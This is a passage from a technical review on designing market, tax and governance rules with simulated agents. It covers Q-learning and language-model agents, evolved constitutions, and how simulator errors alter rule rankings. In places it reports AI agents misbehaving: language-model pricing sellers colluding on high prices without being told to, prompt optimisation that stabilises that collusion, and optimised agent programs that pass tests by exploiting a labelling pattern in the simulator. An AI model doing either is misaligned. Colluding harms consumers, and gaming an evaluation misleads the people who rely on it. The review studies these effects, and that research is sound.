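On average, the learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4 per cent but lost to the two-bound rule. Five of the 25 training runs scored below 0.58. The two-bound rule was the best of only 120 candidates, whereas the planner searched among roughly 10⁵² possible display rules. A designer who already understands the market may do better to try every rule in a small, sensible family of rules.

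The best learned rules scored 0.755. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that one of them leads to the same prices as the two-bound rule, but more reliably. At the low cost, sellers settled at 1.31 in all 25 tests, compared with 20 of 25 under the two-bound rule. The two rules differ only when the sellers' prices differ, and this difference changes the profits sellers earn while exploring. The extra gain thus depends on how Q-learning explores, and they leave open whether it would persist with a different learning program. They also warn that an optimised leader may exploit errors in the simulated followers.

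### ADAGE: one framework for several tasks

Making agents re-learn for every rule is expensive. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' alternative is to train one follower in advance on many possible rules. It then asks the leader a few questions about the current rule and adjusts at once. They tried this in a version of the video game *Space Invaders* in which two players trade ammunition. The average price was 0.66 when the seller was the leader and 0.24 when the buyer was. So far the method handles only one follower. (*Oracles & Followers* (2022) sets out a broader framework that includes the Stackelberg POMDP as a special case.)

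*ADAGE* (short for "adaptive agent-based modelling"), by Evans, Ganesh and colleagues at the bank JP Morgan (2025), also trains agents that can respond to many rules. An outer layer sets numbers, θ, that describe the environment. In the inner layer, the agents observe all or part of θ and learn how to behave given what they see. Researchers can use the same program for different tasks by changing what θ represents and how the outer layer is rewarded.

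| Task | What the outer layer sets | Its reward | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy design | Taxes on income and assets | Households' total reward | Higher welfare than with no taxes |
| Calibration | How costly agents find it to process information | Minus the gap between simulated and real prices | Average error of 0.005, against 0.013 with fully rational agents |
| Scenario generation | A tax on traders who enter or leave a market | Minus the variation in demand | Less variation in seven of nine settings |
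| Robust behaviour | A trader's balance between profit and market share | The variety of balances it tries | One policy matched five that had trained separately |

The calibration data came from an experiment in which people forecast prices. Their market fluctuated more than it would have with rational forecasters, and the outer layer found a level of mental effort that reproduced this. A designer could use the same program first to fit the agents to data and then to choose a rule for them. The Lucas critique would still apply to any part of the fit that changes with the rule.

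Unlike Brero and colleagues, Evans and colleagues don't wait for the agents to settle. The two layers take turns to update, and the search aims for an equilibrium that includes the outer layer. Agents in ADAGE, like those in the AI Economist, learn how to respond to whichever rule they see, so the platform's prices would change as soon as the display rule did. This would avoid the original mistake of holding prices fixed, which always makes displaying everyone the best rule. The method therefore depends on how well the agents have practiced with the values of θ that the outer layer tries.

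*ADAGE* does not compare its method with a planner that waits for its agents to re-learn, and the only alternative it tests to its taxes is no tax. It also recommends a much higher learning rate for the outer layer than for the agents. This looks like a mistake, because agents can keep up with a rule only if they learn faster than it changes.

### Sellers that are language models

Language-model sellers need no training to keep prices high. Sara Fish and her co-authors found that pairs of sellers using GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds without being told to collude. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, note that existing display rules were designed for Q-learning sellers. The cap just above cost should still work on language models, since its proof assumes only that sellers want profit, but a learned rule may lose its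 finer advantages.

Researchers have tested other interventions on such sellers. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used the model DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same two-seller market, with two different prompts. One told the sellers to avoid anything that undermines profitability. The other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Garra measured collusion by

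index = (price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Intervention | Index, "profitability" prompt | Index, "charging less" prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty that grows with past overcharging | 0.08 | −0.09 |
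| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The penalty worked although the sellers never learned its formula and saw only their reduced profits. The third seller had the largest effect, but part of that is ordinary competition, and a platform can't easily add a real seller to every market. Without any intervention, switching from one prompt to the other moved the index by 0.73, more than the warning or the penalty did. A designer who simulated only the second kind of seller would find no collusion to prevent, and would see prices rise slightly under the warning and the penalty. (With seven runs per cell, those small rises may be chance.)

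Written prohibitions did even worse in *Institutional AI* by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026). The firms, run by language models, choose how much of each product to supply and can collude by dividing the products between them. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs. A written ban brought no reliable improvement, but a public rulebook with automatic sanctions reduced that to 5.6 per cent. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes penalising Q-learning sellers during training for signs of retaliation against price cuts. This requires control over how the sellers train, which a platform usually doesn't have.

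The mix of sellers also affects prices. Keppo and colleagues found that two patient language-model sellers charged 22 per cent above the competitive price. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one seller was short-sighted, 7 per cent when one had less data, and 3 per cent with five sellers. When a large model was paired with a small one, the markup was still 21 per cent, because the small model followed the large one's lead. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), only a market where every firm used a different model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. A platform that tests its rule on copies of one model may therefore choose a stricter rule than its real sellers need.

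None of these studies trains a display rule against language-model sellers, but the cost doesn't look prohibitive. Garra's experiments cost about $100 for roughly 50,000 pricing decisions. Testing 1,000 rules for 300 rounds each, with two sellers, would take 600,000 decisions, or around $1,200 at that rate.

Three hundred rounds may not be enough, though, because the sellers' owners can adapt too. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which a second language model rewrites the sellers' prompts after each run of the market. The sellers' collusion became more stable and carried over to new settings. A simulation that scores a rule after such sellers have re-learned would have to include this rewriting in its equilibrium phase.

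## Populations of language-model agents: searching tax schedules and constitutions

A language-model agent can read a rule and respond at once, whereas a reinforcement learner has to practise under it, often for thousands of rounds, before a designer can judge the rule by the learner's behaviour. The agent's behaviour comes from a *prompt*, the text the model receives before it acts. The prompt may describe a person or a job, list the available actions, report earlier results and state the rule. The model's internal settings stay fixed, but the agent can learn during a run by reading a record of what it tried and how well that worked. The designer can test another rule by changing a few lines of text.

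In some simulations the model plays a person, such as a nurse deciding how many hours to work. Its answers are then guesses about people, and may be poor ones. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) found that larger models generally predict people's opinions and behaviour better, but don't match human biases such as risk aversion any more closely. That shortcoming would matter to a designer of taxes or insurance. When the real population will consist of AI agents, the model can play itself, and the designer needs no theory of human behaviour.

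The rule can be a plain sentence in a prompt, but it is then only an instruction. Niranjani and colleagues let six agents propose and vote on amendments to an initially blank constitution every ten turns. In 29 of 30 runs, the agents adopted some kind of penalty. One group playing the pool game voted to deduct any shortfall in a member's contribution automatically, but the simulator did not make the deduction. The agents' own constitutions still raised the average score in that game from 0.34 to 0.38, so unenforced rules had some effect. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) recommends building institutions instead of writing instructions, citing the simulated market in which a written ban on collusion failed and automatic sanctions worked.

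Agents can also write rules that a computer enforces. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that share a fishery write their laws as short Python programs, vote on them and live under them. This self-government increased the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity.

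The choice of rules can make a large difference to such agents. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) modelled teams of agents on seven historical political institutions, and the best institution outscored the worst by more than 57 percentage points with the same underlying model. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing the rules of a market affected outcomes about as much as switching to another model family.

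### Large populations on a small budget

Every decision by a language-model agent normally requires a query to the model. In *APS* (2026), one full simulation of a million agents took 8 million queries. At the price Garra paid for pricing decisions, about a fifth of a cent each, that run would cost $16,000, and comparing 90 rules with two runs each would cost almost $3 million. Even with only six agents, Niranjani and colleagues' simulations took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 hours each, and the whole study took about 500 hours of computing. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that the money and time required can prevent researchers from repeating runs enough to measure how much outcomes vary.

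Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, reduce the number of queries by using *archetypes*. Agents whose prompts would be identical share one archetype. The model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to go to work this week, M times for each archetype. The simulator turns the answers into a probability:

p = (number of yes answers) / M

Each agent then makes its own random draw with probability p, so agents of the same archetype can act differently. Chopra and colleagues simulated all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each prompt included a person's age, gender, income and location, along with local case numbers and any stimulus payment. One weekly decision for the whole city took only 400 queries.

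They then tested how well different kinds of agent could forecast infections and unemployment, with at most 300 queries per step:

| Agents | Number simulated | Error, unemployment | Error, infections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| One query per agent | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The individually queried agents probably did worst because there were so few of them. If one New Yorker in a thousand is infected, a sample of 300 will usually contain no infected person, so the simulated epidemic can't start.

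Archetypes lose some detail. With M = 3, which Chopra and colleagues used to test employment decisions, p can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A payment that moved an archetype's true probability from 0.50 to 0.55 would usually leave its p unchanged, although much of the error averages out over a hundred archetypes. Independent draws also make crowds too predictable. If 20,000 agents each stay at home with probability 0.6, the number at home will almost always be within 200 of 12,000. Real people copy one another, so actual numbers can vary much more. The method may suit AI agents better than people, since ten thousand copies of one model with one prompt actually share the same probabilities.

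Other simulators reduce model queries in similar ways. *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (2026) coordinates the updates of agents in a network. With up to 10,000 agents, this took fewer queries than full simulations and gave similar results. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), a simulated financial market, a model produces one reading of the market for each type of investor, and a formula with a little random noise turns that reading into individual orders. OASIS, a social-media simulator described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), handles up to a million agents, partly by not querying the model for every action. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) sets out a design for simulating a billion.

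Researchers can also train a small network to imitate the language model's answers. According to *APS*, this network generally needs new training data when the language model, prompt format or population changes. This is a problem for comparing written rules, because the network's training data may not include the language model's responses to a new rule.

### The LLM Economist

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, returned to income tax, using language models as both workers and planner. They drew the skills of 100 workers from a curve fitted to the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, so incomes match the American distribution if everyone works 40 hours a week. Each worker also has a *persona*, a short description of their age, occupation and opinions. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success, and another is a 45-year-old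 teacher who considers taxes a civic duty.

At each step, a worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week and earns skill × hours. The government taxes this income and returns the revenue in equal shares. In the main version,

utility = value of income after tax − cost of working − penalty if dissatisfied

The language model judges whether someone with that persona would be satisfied. In one example, the entrepreneur earns about $180,000 and is satisfied because she or he keeps 68 cents of the next dollar after tax, above a target of 65 cents. The penalty for a tax rate one bracket out of line is half the worker's utility.

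Workers find their best hours by trial and error, with help from the prompts. One prompt contains the advice to work more than 10 hours because working less has reduced utility. Part of the workers' response to a tax therefore comes from an ordinary search procedure rather than from the model's prediction of how a teacher or an entrepreneur would behave.

The planner receives the spread of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best schedules so far. Once per tax year it can change the rate in each of the seven US federal brackets by up to 20 percentage points. It is prompted first to try varied rates and later to settle on those that scored best. In one test, the planner reached 85 per cent of the best possible welfare with both instructions, 78 per cent without the first and 63 per cent without the second.

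The planner also had to give the workers time to adjust to each tax schedule. It reached 62 per cent of the optimum with tax years of 8 steps, 85 per cent with 64 steps and 90 per cent with 128. Tax years of 256 steps brought no further improvement, because the workers' utilities had stopped changing after about 120 steps. Language-model agents can read a new schedule immediately, but a planner that scores it immediately will still be judging it before the agents have adapted, which Brero and colleagues' waiting period prevents.

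With 100 workers, the planner's schedule produced 93 per cent more welfare than the US federal rates for 2024, and a schedule that Karten and colleagues call "Saez" produced 114 per cent more. They couldn't estimate a single elasticity for all seven brackets, so instead of using the Saez formula, they tried a grid of rates near the planner's schedule and kept the best. The result was 11 per cent more welfare than under the planner's schedule (2.14/1.93), so the planner had evidently stopped short of the optimum.

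Karten and colleagues did use the formula in a simpler version with three brackets and no dissatisfaction penalty, again starting from the planner's schedule, and the formula also beat the planner. Neither comparison supports their claim in the abstract that the planner's solutions improve welfare "relative to Saez solutions". In the introduction they claim only that welfare is similar. They also suggest that letting workers elect a new planner each year can beat the best fixed tax, but their evidence is a run in which welfare jumped under some planners and drifted under others. In a society of three workers, two kept electing each other and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

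The 93 per cent gain over US rates is hard to interpret because it comes from the version with the dissatisfaction penalty, where the planner can raise welfare by setting taxes that the personas approve of. For one worker described by Karten and colleagues, the planner removed almost the entire penalty between the first tax year and the last. A language model wrote the personas' opinions, so the measured welfare depends partly on that text.

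The welfare function adds to the difficulty, because it divides each worker's utility by the worker's income before tax:

W = sum over workers of (utility / income)

Suppose a worker earns 100 and has a utility of 50, which adds 0.5 to the score. A new tax discourages work, and the worker's earnings fall to 50 and utility to 40. The worker is worse off but now adds 0.8 to the score. If the weights always added up to the same total, the score would at least fall when this happened to everyone.

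All of these workers and planners used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Replacing it with GPT-4o raised the result from 90 to 98 per cent of the maximum. GPT-4o apparently ran the workers as well as the planner, so it isn't clear which of them improved. Larger populations are possible but slow to simulate. With 1,000 workers, each step took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so a tax year of 128 steps would take about 43 minutes.

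### Evolving a constitution

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* applies the same idea to written rules, for agents that act as themselves. Six agents, all running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, spend 40 turns on a 6-by-6 grid. Three need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 of gems to build a market. Each agent sees only its own cell and the cells around it. Each turn it can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, attacking or stealing. An attack has a one-in-four chance of killing its target.

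After every tenth turn, an "overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two remain at the end. The researchers rate each run by its Stability Score, the composite of building work, survival and conflict given earlier. Because at most a third of the agents survive, this score can't exceed 0.6.

The search works as follows:

1. Start three separate populations, called islands, from a constitution that tells agents to sabotage, hoard and protect themselves.
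2. On each island, pick a constitution, usually one of the better ones. Show it to a language model along with its score, and ask for an improved version.
3. Run the new version twice and average the scores.
4. Sort constitutions by their number of rules and their score, and keep only the best of each kind. This stops near-copies of one constitution from filling the island.
5. Every five rounds, copy the best fifth of each island's constitutions to the next island.

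Thirty rounds on three islands produced about 90 new constitutions. The starting constitution scored 0, and the best score rose to 0.254 by round 11 and 0.517 by round 18. The winning constitution appeared in round 23. Its first rule, "Deposit First", is "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." Another rule lets an agent broadcast a message only from a cell with at least two units of a resource its team needs, and the last forbids attacks except in immediate retaliation.

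The researchers compared the winning constitution with its starting point, with one based on the principles "helpful, harmless, honest", and with one they asked Claude 4.5 Opus to write. Each score is an average of ten runs.

| Constitution | Score | Building work completed | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage and hoard | 0.000 | 26% | 10% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62% |
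| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 55% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 1% |

### Why specific orders beat principles here

In this game, sending a message uses up a turn. Agents with the "honest" principle kept announcing where they were and what they had found, even while carrying wood they could have deposited. They took an average of 3.2 turns to deposit what they had gathered, compared with 1.1 under the evolved constitution. Claude's constitution had the same flaw because it included an instruction to share information through messages. In one complete run with the evolved constitution, the agents sent only three messages.

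The researchers also argue that agents following the same specific orders can predict one another, so they have less need to talk. In Niranjani and colleagues' later version of the game, an agent can send a message and take a physical action in the same turn, which helps to separate this effect from the loss of actions to talking. Agents with an evolved constitution still completed 92 per cent of the building work, compared with 62 per cent for agents with no constitution, so specific orders can help even when agents don't have to give up an action to send a message.

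That version also included agents with no constitution. All the agents in the first study had one of four constitutions, so we don't know whether "helpful, harmless, honest" was better than nothing. The 62 per cent for agents with no constitution is far above the 30 per cent for "helpful, harmless, honest", but the agents with no constitution also had free messages and 80 turns instead of 40.

Specific orders work well here because the same action is nearly always right. For example, an agent carrying wood for the shelter should deposit it. In a bartering game, however, Niranjani and colleagues found no significant benefit from evolved rules. Agents scored 0.44 with the rules and 0.43 without them. Whether to accept an offer depends on what both traders own and want, which a fixed order can't specify in advance.

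### Testing the comparison

Survival was the same under all the peaceful constitutions, so the evolved constitution's entire lead over "helpful, harmless, honest" comes from building work, which has a weight of 0.5: 0.5 × (0.91 − 0.30) ≈ 0.31. One of the evolved rules requires agents to keep their deposits above the lowest teammate's. This can't save lives overall, since the overseer removes somebody every time, but it makes agents compete, which is useful here because they compete by depositing.

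The comparison also favored the search, which produced about 90 constitutions and learned from their scores, whereas Claude wrote one and never saw a result. The researchers state that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print leaves out the score formula and limits agents to carrying one item at a time, a limit that the appendix doesn't set. A fairer comparison would have let Claude revise its rules after each score. The study also didn't test specific orders written by a person who knew the game. Such a person might well have thought of "deposit immediately", so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain required a search.

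The winning constitution scored consistently, between 0.55 and 0.57 in all ten runs. But the appendix lists a single random seed for the grid, so all ten runs may have used the same map, and the search may have tuned the constitution to that map.

A more basic problem is that it is unclear which world the winning constitution suits, because the program must differ from its description. The overseer removes one agent after every ten turns, so the agents have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 actions in total. Under the printed rules, an agent gathers one unit at a time, so they could collect at most 180 of the 300 units, even if nobody moved or made a deposit. Completing 91 per cent of the work would take more than 250 units. Perhaps the program lets agents gather several units at once. The ranking may still be right, since all four constitutions presumably faced the same program.

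The search was not very reliable. Three attempts with one island reached 0.536, 0.364 and 0.255, and two attempts with three islands reached 0.577 and 0.530. The researchers credit the islands with helping the search avoid dead ends. However, a search with three islands also tries three times as many constitutions per round, which could explain some of the improvement.

Two runs per candidate may also be too few. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) pitted three agents using the evolved constitution against three attackers on a larger grid without an overseer. They evolved the attackers' constitution to minimize the first group's score. With two runs per candidate, the attackers' fitness (1 minus that group's score) peaked at 0.87 in generation 5 but fell to 0.51 by generation 30. The language model that wrote the edits kept adding rules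 about productive work, and the scores were too noisy for the search to filter them out. With five runs per candidate, the attackers finished at 0.83. Kumar and colleagues ran each search only once, so chance may account for part of the difference. A hand-written 20-line program did better than the attackers from either search, killing all its opponents by turn 8.

They ran another experiment in which the attackers also had their own projects, and the attackers' fitness was their lead over the other group. The evolved constitution kept its users ahead in all 30 generations, by 0.27 on average. So it has some use outside the world that produced it, although the new grid still rewarded gathering and depositing the same materials.

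### Recommendation rules for a simulated social network

Social platforms usually test a new recommendation rule on some of their users, who suffer any harm it does. In *PolicySim*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use simulated users instead. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on real Twitter data. It first learned to reproduce what a user with a given profile did and wrote, and then to prefer the real user's response to alternatives the model made up. The simulated users post, reply, follow and unfollow one another, and remember what they have read.

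The trained model chose the same action as the real user 66 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the same model without this training and 36 per cent for random choice. The standard deviation over five runs was about 20 percentage points, so the benefit of training is uncertain. To check the behaviour of the whole population, Huang and colleagues gave the simulated users news about the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the United States in 2022. Average opinion fell and then recovered. They consider this realistic but don't compare it with polls.

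The planner in *PolicySim* is a *bandit*, a program that repeatedly picks from a set of options and learns from the rewards. Each option is a post to show to a particular user. One neural network predicts the reward, and a second estimates how far that prediction is too low, so the planner also tries options it knows little about. To encourage contact between opposing sides without encouraging abuse, the reward is

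reward = (difference between author's and reader's stance)/2 × engagement × discount for toxicity

where a stance runs from −1 to 1. Huang and colleagues tested the planner on a debate about anti-abortion laws, alongside two standard bandit methods, ε-greedy and UCB.

| Recommendation rule | Share of interactions between opposing sides | Toxicity | Average stance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.01 |
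| ε-greedy | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.18 |
| UCB | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.03 |
| PolicySim | 0.56 | 0.039 | 0.38 |

The *PolicySim* planner achieved the most contact and the least toxicity, but average opinion moved 0.36 towards support for the laws. The reward doesn't include average opinion, so the planner wasn't penalized for changing it. A platform that adopted this rule to improve debate might shift its users' politics by accident. UCB produced almost as much contact with hardly any shift, though with more toxicity. The table doesn't show variation between runs, so some of the shift may be chance. Huang and colleagues' interpretation of the stance figures covers only their spread, which they describe as reduced, although it rose from 0.47 to 0.48.

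In a second test, a fifth of the users began by posting misinformation, and the planner controlled how visible each user's posts were. The misinformation ratio was 40 per cent with no intervention, 26 per cent with ε-greedy and 24 per cent with the *PolicySim* planner. The planner received a reward when a user stopped being misinformed. The simulator records whether each user is misinformed, but a real platform would have to infer this from their posts.

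## When the simulator is wrong: how the ranking of rules changes

Every simulator differs from the real setting somewhere, but a difference matters only if it changes the order of the rules. Many differences are harmless, because the designer only needs the simulator to rank the best rule first, and it can do that even if every score is wrong.

Errors can enter a simulator in five places. The table gives an example of each from the pool game, in which six agents choose how many tokens to put into a shared pool.

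| Kind of error | In the simulator | In the real setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs | The pool grows by half | The pool shrinks by a quarter |
| Environment | Agents see what the others contributed | Contributions are secret |
| Agent model | Agents ignore a fine | Agents respond to a fine |
| Population mix | All six agents want tokens | Two of the six never contribute, whatever it costs them |
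| Interaction details | Agents choose at the same time | Agents choose one after another |

Errors of different kinds can also combine. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplies all the payoffs in a social dilemma by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. A rational agent would behave the same at every scale, because scaling doesn't change which action is better. Across six models and five languages, scale alone explained only 4.3 per cent of the variation in average behaviour, but the combination of scale and model explained 19.1 per cent. A designer who enters payoffs in cents instead of dollars may therefore make one model more cooperative and another less cooperative.

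### How large an error can the ranking survive?

Write W(r) for the real welfare under rule r and Ŵ(r) for its simulated score, and suppose the two differ by at most e for every rule. Let r̂ be the rule with the highest simulated score and r* the rule that is really best. The regret from choosing r̂ is then

W(r*) − W(r̂) = [W(r*) − Ŵ(r*)] + [Ŵ(r*) − Ŵ(r̂)] + [Ŵ(r̂) − W(r̂)]

The first and last brackets are each at most e. The middle bracket can't be positive, because no rule has a higher simulated score than r̂. So the regret is at most 2e.

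The same reasoning applies to any two rules. If rule A beats rule B by more than 2e in the simulator, A also beats B in the real setting, since A's score can fall by at most e and B's can rise by at most e. With simulated scores of 0.60 and 0.55, the order is certain to hold if e is 0.02 but not if e is 0.03.

Regret reaches 2e only if the simulator overrates the chosen rule by e, underrates the best rule by e, and gives both the same score. If it overrates every rule by the same amount, the errors cancel and the regret is zero, however large the error. Rearranging the equation shows what matters:

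regret = (overestimate of the chosen rule − overestimate of the best rule) − simulated lead of the chosen rule

When the simulated pool grew but the real one shrank, the simulator overestimated the score with the fine by 45 tokens and predicted the score without it exactly. It predicted that the fine would score 30 tokens higher, so the regret from choosing the fine was 45 − 0 − 30 = 15 tokens, compared with a general bound of 90.

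Epidemic forecasts show that large errors can leave a ranking intact. For *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Shea, Borchering and colleagues asked 16 teams to model four plans for reopening workplaces in an American county of about 100,000 people in 2020. The teams' 17 models predicted widely varying numbers of infections under immediate reopening, but all ranked it worst. They also mostly agreed on how to rank the other plans, which Shea and colleagues had not expected. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* cites a similar result for Ebola.

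The plans were probably easier to rank consistently because they differ mainly in how long workplaces stay closed, and any model in which people infect one another at work will rank a longer closure higher. Rules that work in different ways, such as a fine and a reputation system, have no such natural order.

The agreement can also disappear when the welfare function includes the downsides of each plan. The table uses the models' combined median projections and counts each day of closure as 100 infections. The last column is for a model that projects a quarter as many infections under every plan.

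| Plan | Infections | Days closed | Total cost | Total cost, a quarter of the infections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay closed for six months | 8,527 | 184 | 26,927 | 20,532 |
| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of the peak | 16,354 | 129 | 29,254 | 16,989 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 25,974 | 96 | 35,574 | 16,094 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 | 48,100 | 12,025 |

Both models rank the plans in the same order by infections but in opposite orders by total cost. A proportional error can change the ranking unless it affects the whole score.

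### A payoff error in the pool game

Niranjani and colleagues tested what happens to a constitution when the payoffs change. They first compared groups that had no rules, groups that voted on rules as they played, and groups given a constitution that a search had evolved beforehand. The table gives the average Stability Score over ten runs.

| Environment | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
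| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building on a grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Pool game, m = 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Barter | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules clearly won the first two games but not barter. For the pool game, the search had produced three short orders: contribute all 10 tokens every round, spend one token to punish somebody who contributed less, and announce that you will contribute 10. The best-scoring group of voters instead adopted a minimum contribution of 1 per cent of a player's wealth, a maximum of 10 per cent, and two schemes to help poorer players.

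None of the 30 voting groups across the three games adopted a rule that agents should pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. The search also had an advantage because its prompt included the scoring formula and the fact that full contribution was best for the group.

That information was true only because m, the number that multiplies the pool, was 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues then ran the same evolved constitution with m at 1.0 and 0.75. The voters wrote new rules in every run and could see the current m. The last column shows the group's calculated score if everyone kept all their tokens and nobody punished anyone.

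| m | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules | Everyone keeps everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.350 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.600 |

The evolved constitution fell from first place to last, although its own score hardly moved. This happened because the score measures productivity by dividing the agents' average wealth by the wealth they would have if everyone contributed everything for all 40 rounds. An agent under full contribution earns 10m tokens a round, and the divisor also grows by 10m a round, so m cancels.

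The rest of the score depends only on how long the agents last. The overseer removes one agent after rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the six agents play 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 40 + 40 = 180 rounds out of a possible 240, or 75 per cent. A third of the agents survive, so the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.475 at any m, even though each agent's income fell from 15 tokens a round at m = 1.5 to 7.5 at m = 0.75.

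If every agent keeps all its tokens, each earns 10 tokens a round at any m, but the benchmark used to score those earnings shrinks as m falls. The score is therefore 0.1 + 0.375/m, which exceeds the score for full contribution once m drops below 1.

If m = 1.5 is the simulator and m = 0.75 is the real setting, the simulator underrates the score with no rules by 0.181, the voted rules by 0.156 and the evolved rules by only 0.007. With e = 0.181, a lead would have to exceed 0.362 to be safe. The evolved rules scored highest in the simulator, but they led the voted rules by only 0.090. In the real setting they score 0.477 and the voted rules score 0.536, so choosing the evolved rules lowers the score by 0.059. A designer who launched the evolved rules and compared their score with the forecast would not have noticed the mistake, because the simulator's large errors were in the scores of the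 alternatives.

Part of the evolved constitution's lead at m = 1.5 may come from preventing pointless punishment, which would be useful at any m. In the row for m = 1.0, contributions don't change the group's total wealth, so every group should score 0.475 unless its members destroy tokens by punishing one another. The groups without rules scored 0.422. The appendix lists no punishment in any run, but the scores are slightly lower than the formula gives for the listed productivity, by about the amount that punishment would remove.

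The voters did better than the old constitution because they had newer information, so the experiment doesn't show that voting is a better way to find rules when payoffs are uncertain. Nobody evolved a new constitution at m = 0.75. A search with the right m in its prompt might well have found "contribute nothing", which would have beaten the voted rules.

### Errors in the environment

A rule can also depend on an unintended regularity in the simulator. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) includes three programs that an optimiser produced for teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to avoid an unsafe option, and they could look up which option was unsafe and tell each other. All three programs succeeded in every test case that the optimiser had not used.

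One program had agents look up the unsafe option every time. The other two almost never did, and relied instead on a pattern in how the simulator ranked and labelled the options. When the researchers changed only the labelling, the first program still succeeded every time. The success rate of the other two fell to 12.5 per cent when the labels were balanced and to zero when they were reversed. Fresh test cases had not revealed this difference between the programs because those cases contained the same pattern.

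More often, the designer knows that a relationship exists but not how strong it is. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, the AI Economist team's 2021 pandemic study, was an early test of errors in calibrating that strength. Agents representing the US states learned how strict to make their Covid-19 restrictions, while the planner, representing the federal government, learned how much to pay citizens. In the simulator, federal welfare was 4.7 per cent higher under the learned policies than under those governments actually used.

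Without retraining the policies, the team then varied the effect of restrictions on infections by up to 15 per cent either way, and their effect on unemployment by up to 50 per cent. The learned policies stayed ahead except when both effects changed a lot. This may be partly because they take current infections and unemployment as inputs, so they set different restrictions when the epidemic goes differently. Similarly, a display rule that depended on sellers' prices coped with higher costs, while a fixed price cap did not. An order to contribute 10 tokens every round is also fixed, so it doesn't adjust to changing conditions.

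The test compared the learned policies only with what governments actually did, so it gives little evidence about whether they would also have beaten a third option, which a designer choosing among many rules needs to know. The test also varied the strength of two relationships but not their form. In every version, the virus never spread between states, and a given level of restriction always had the same effect, no matter how tired of it people were. The simulator explained only 54 per cent of the variation in unemployment and 35 per cent of the variation in deaths in early 2021.

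### The same market with different models

A designer can isolate errors in the agent model by keeping the rules and payoffs fixed and replacing the agents. *Artificial Institutions* provides a small market for doing this. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade one unit per period. The best outcome is three trades, which create a surplus of (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120.

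The market ran under five formats:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers post prices and each buyer accepts one or passes.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers post prices and sellers choose.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time in random order, and each can accept a standing offer, post one or pass.
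- In bilateral bargaining, a program pairs buyers and sellers at random, both name a price, and they trade if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's.

The table shows the percentage of the possible surplus that each model family achieved over ten markets of five periods each. All four models date from 2025.

| Format | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
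| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted-offer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
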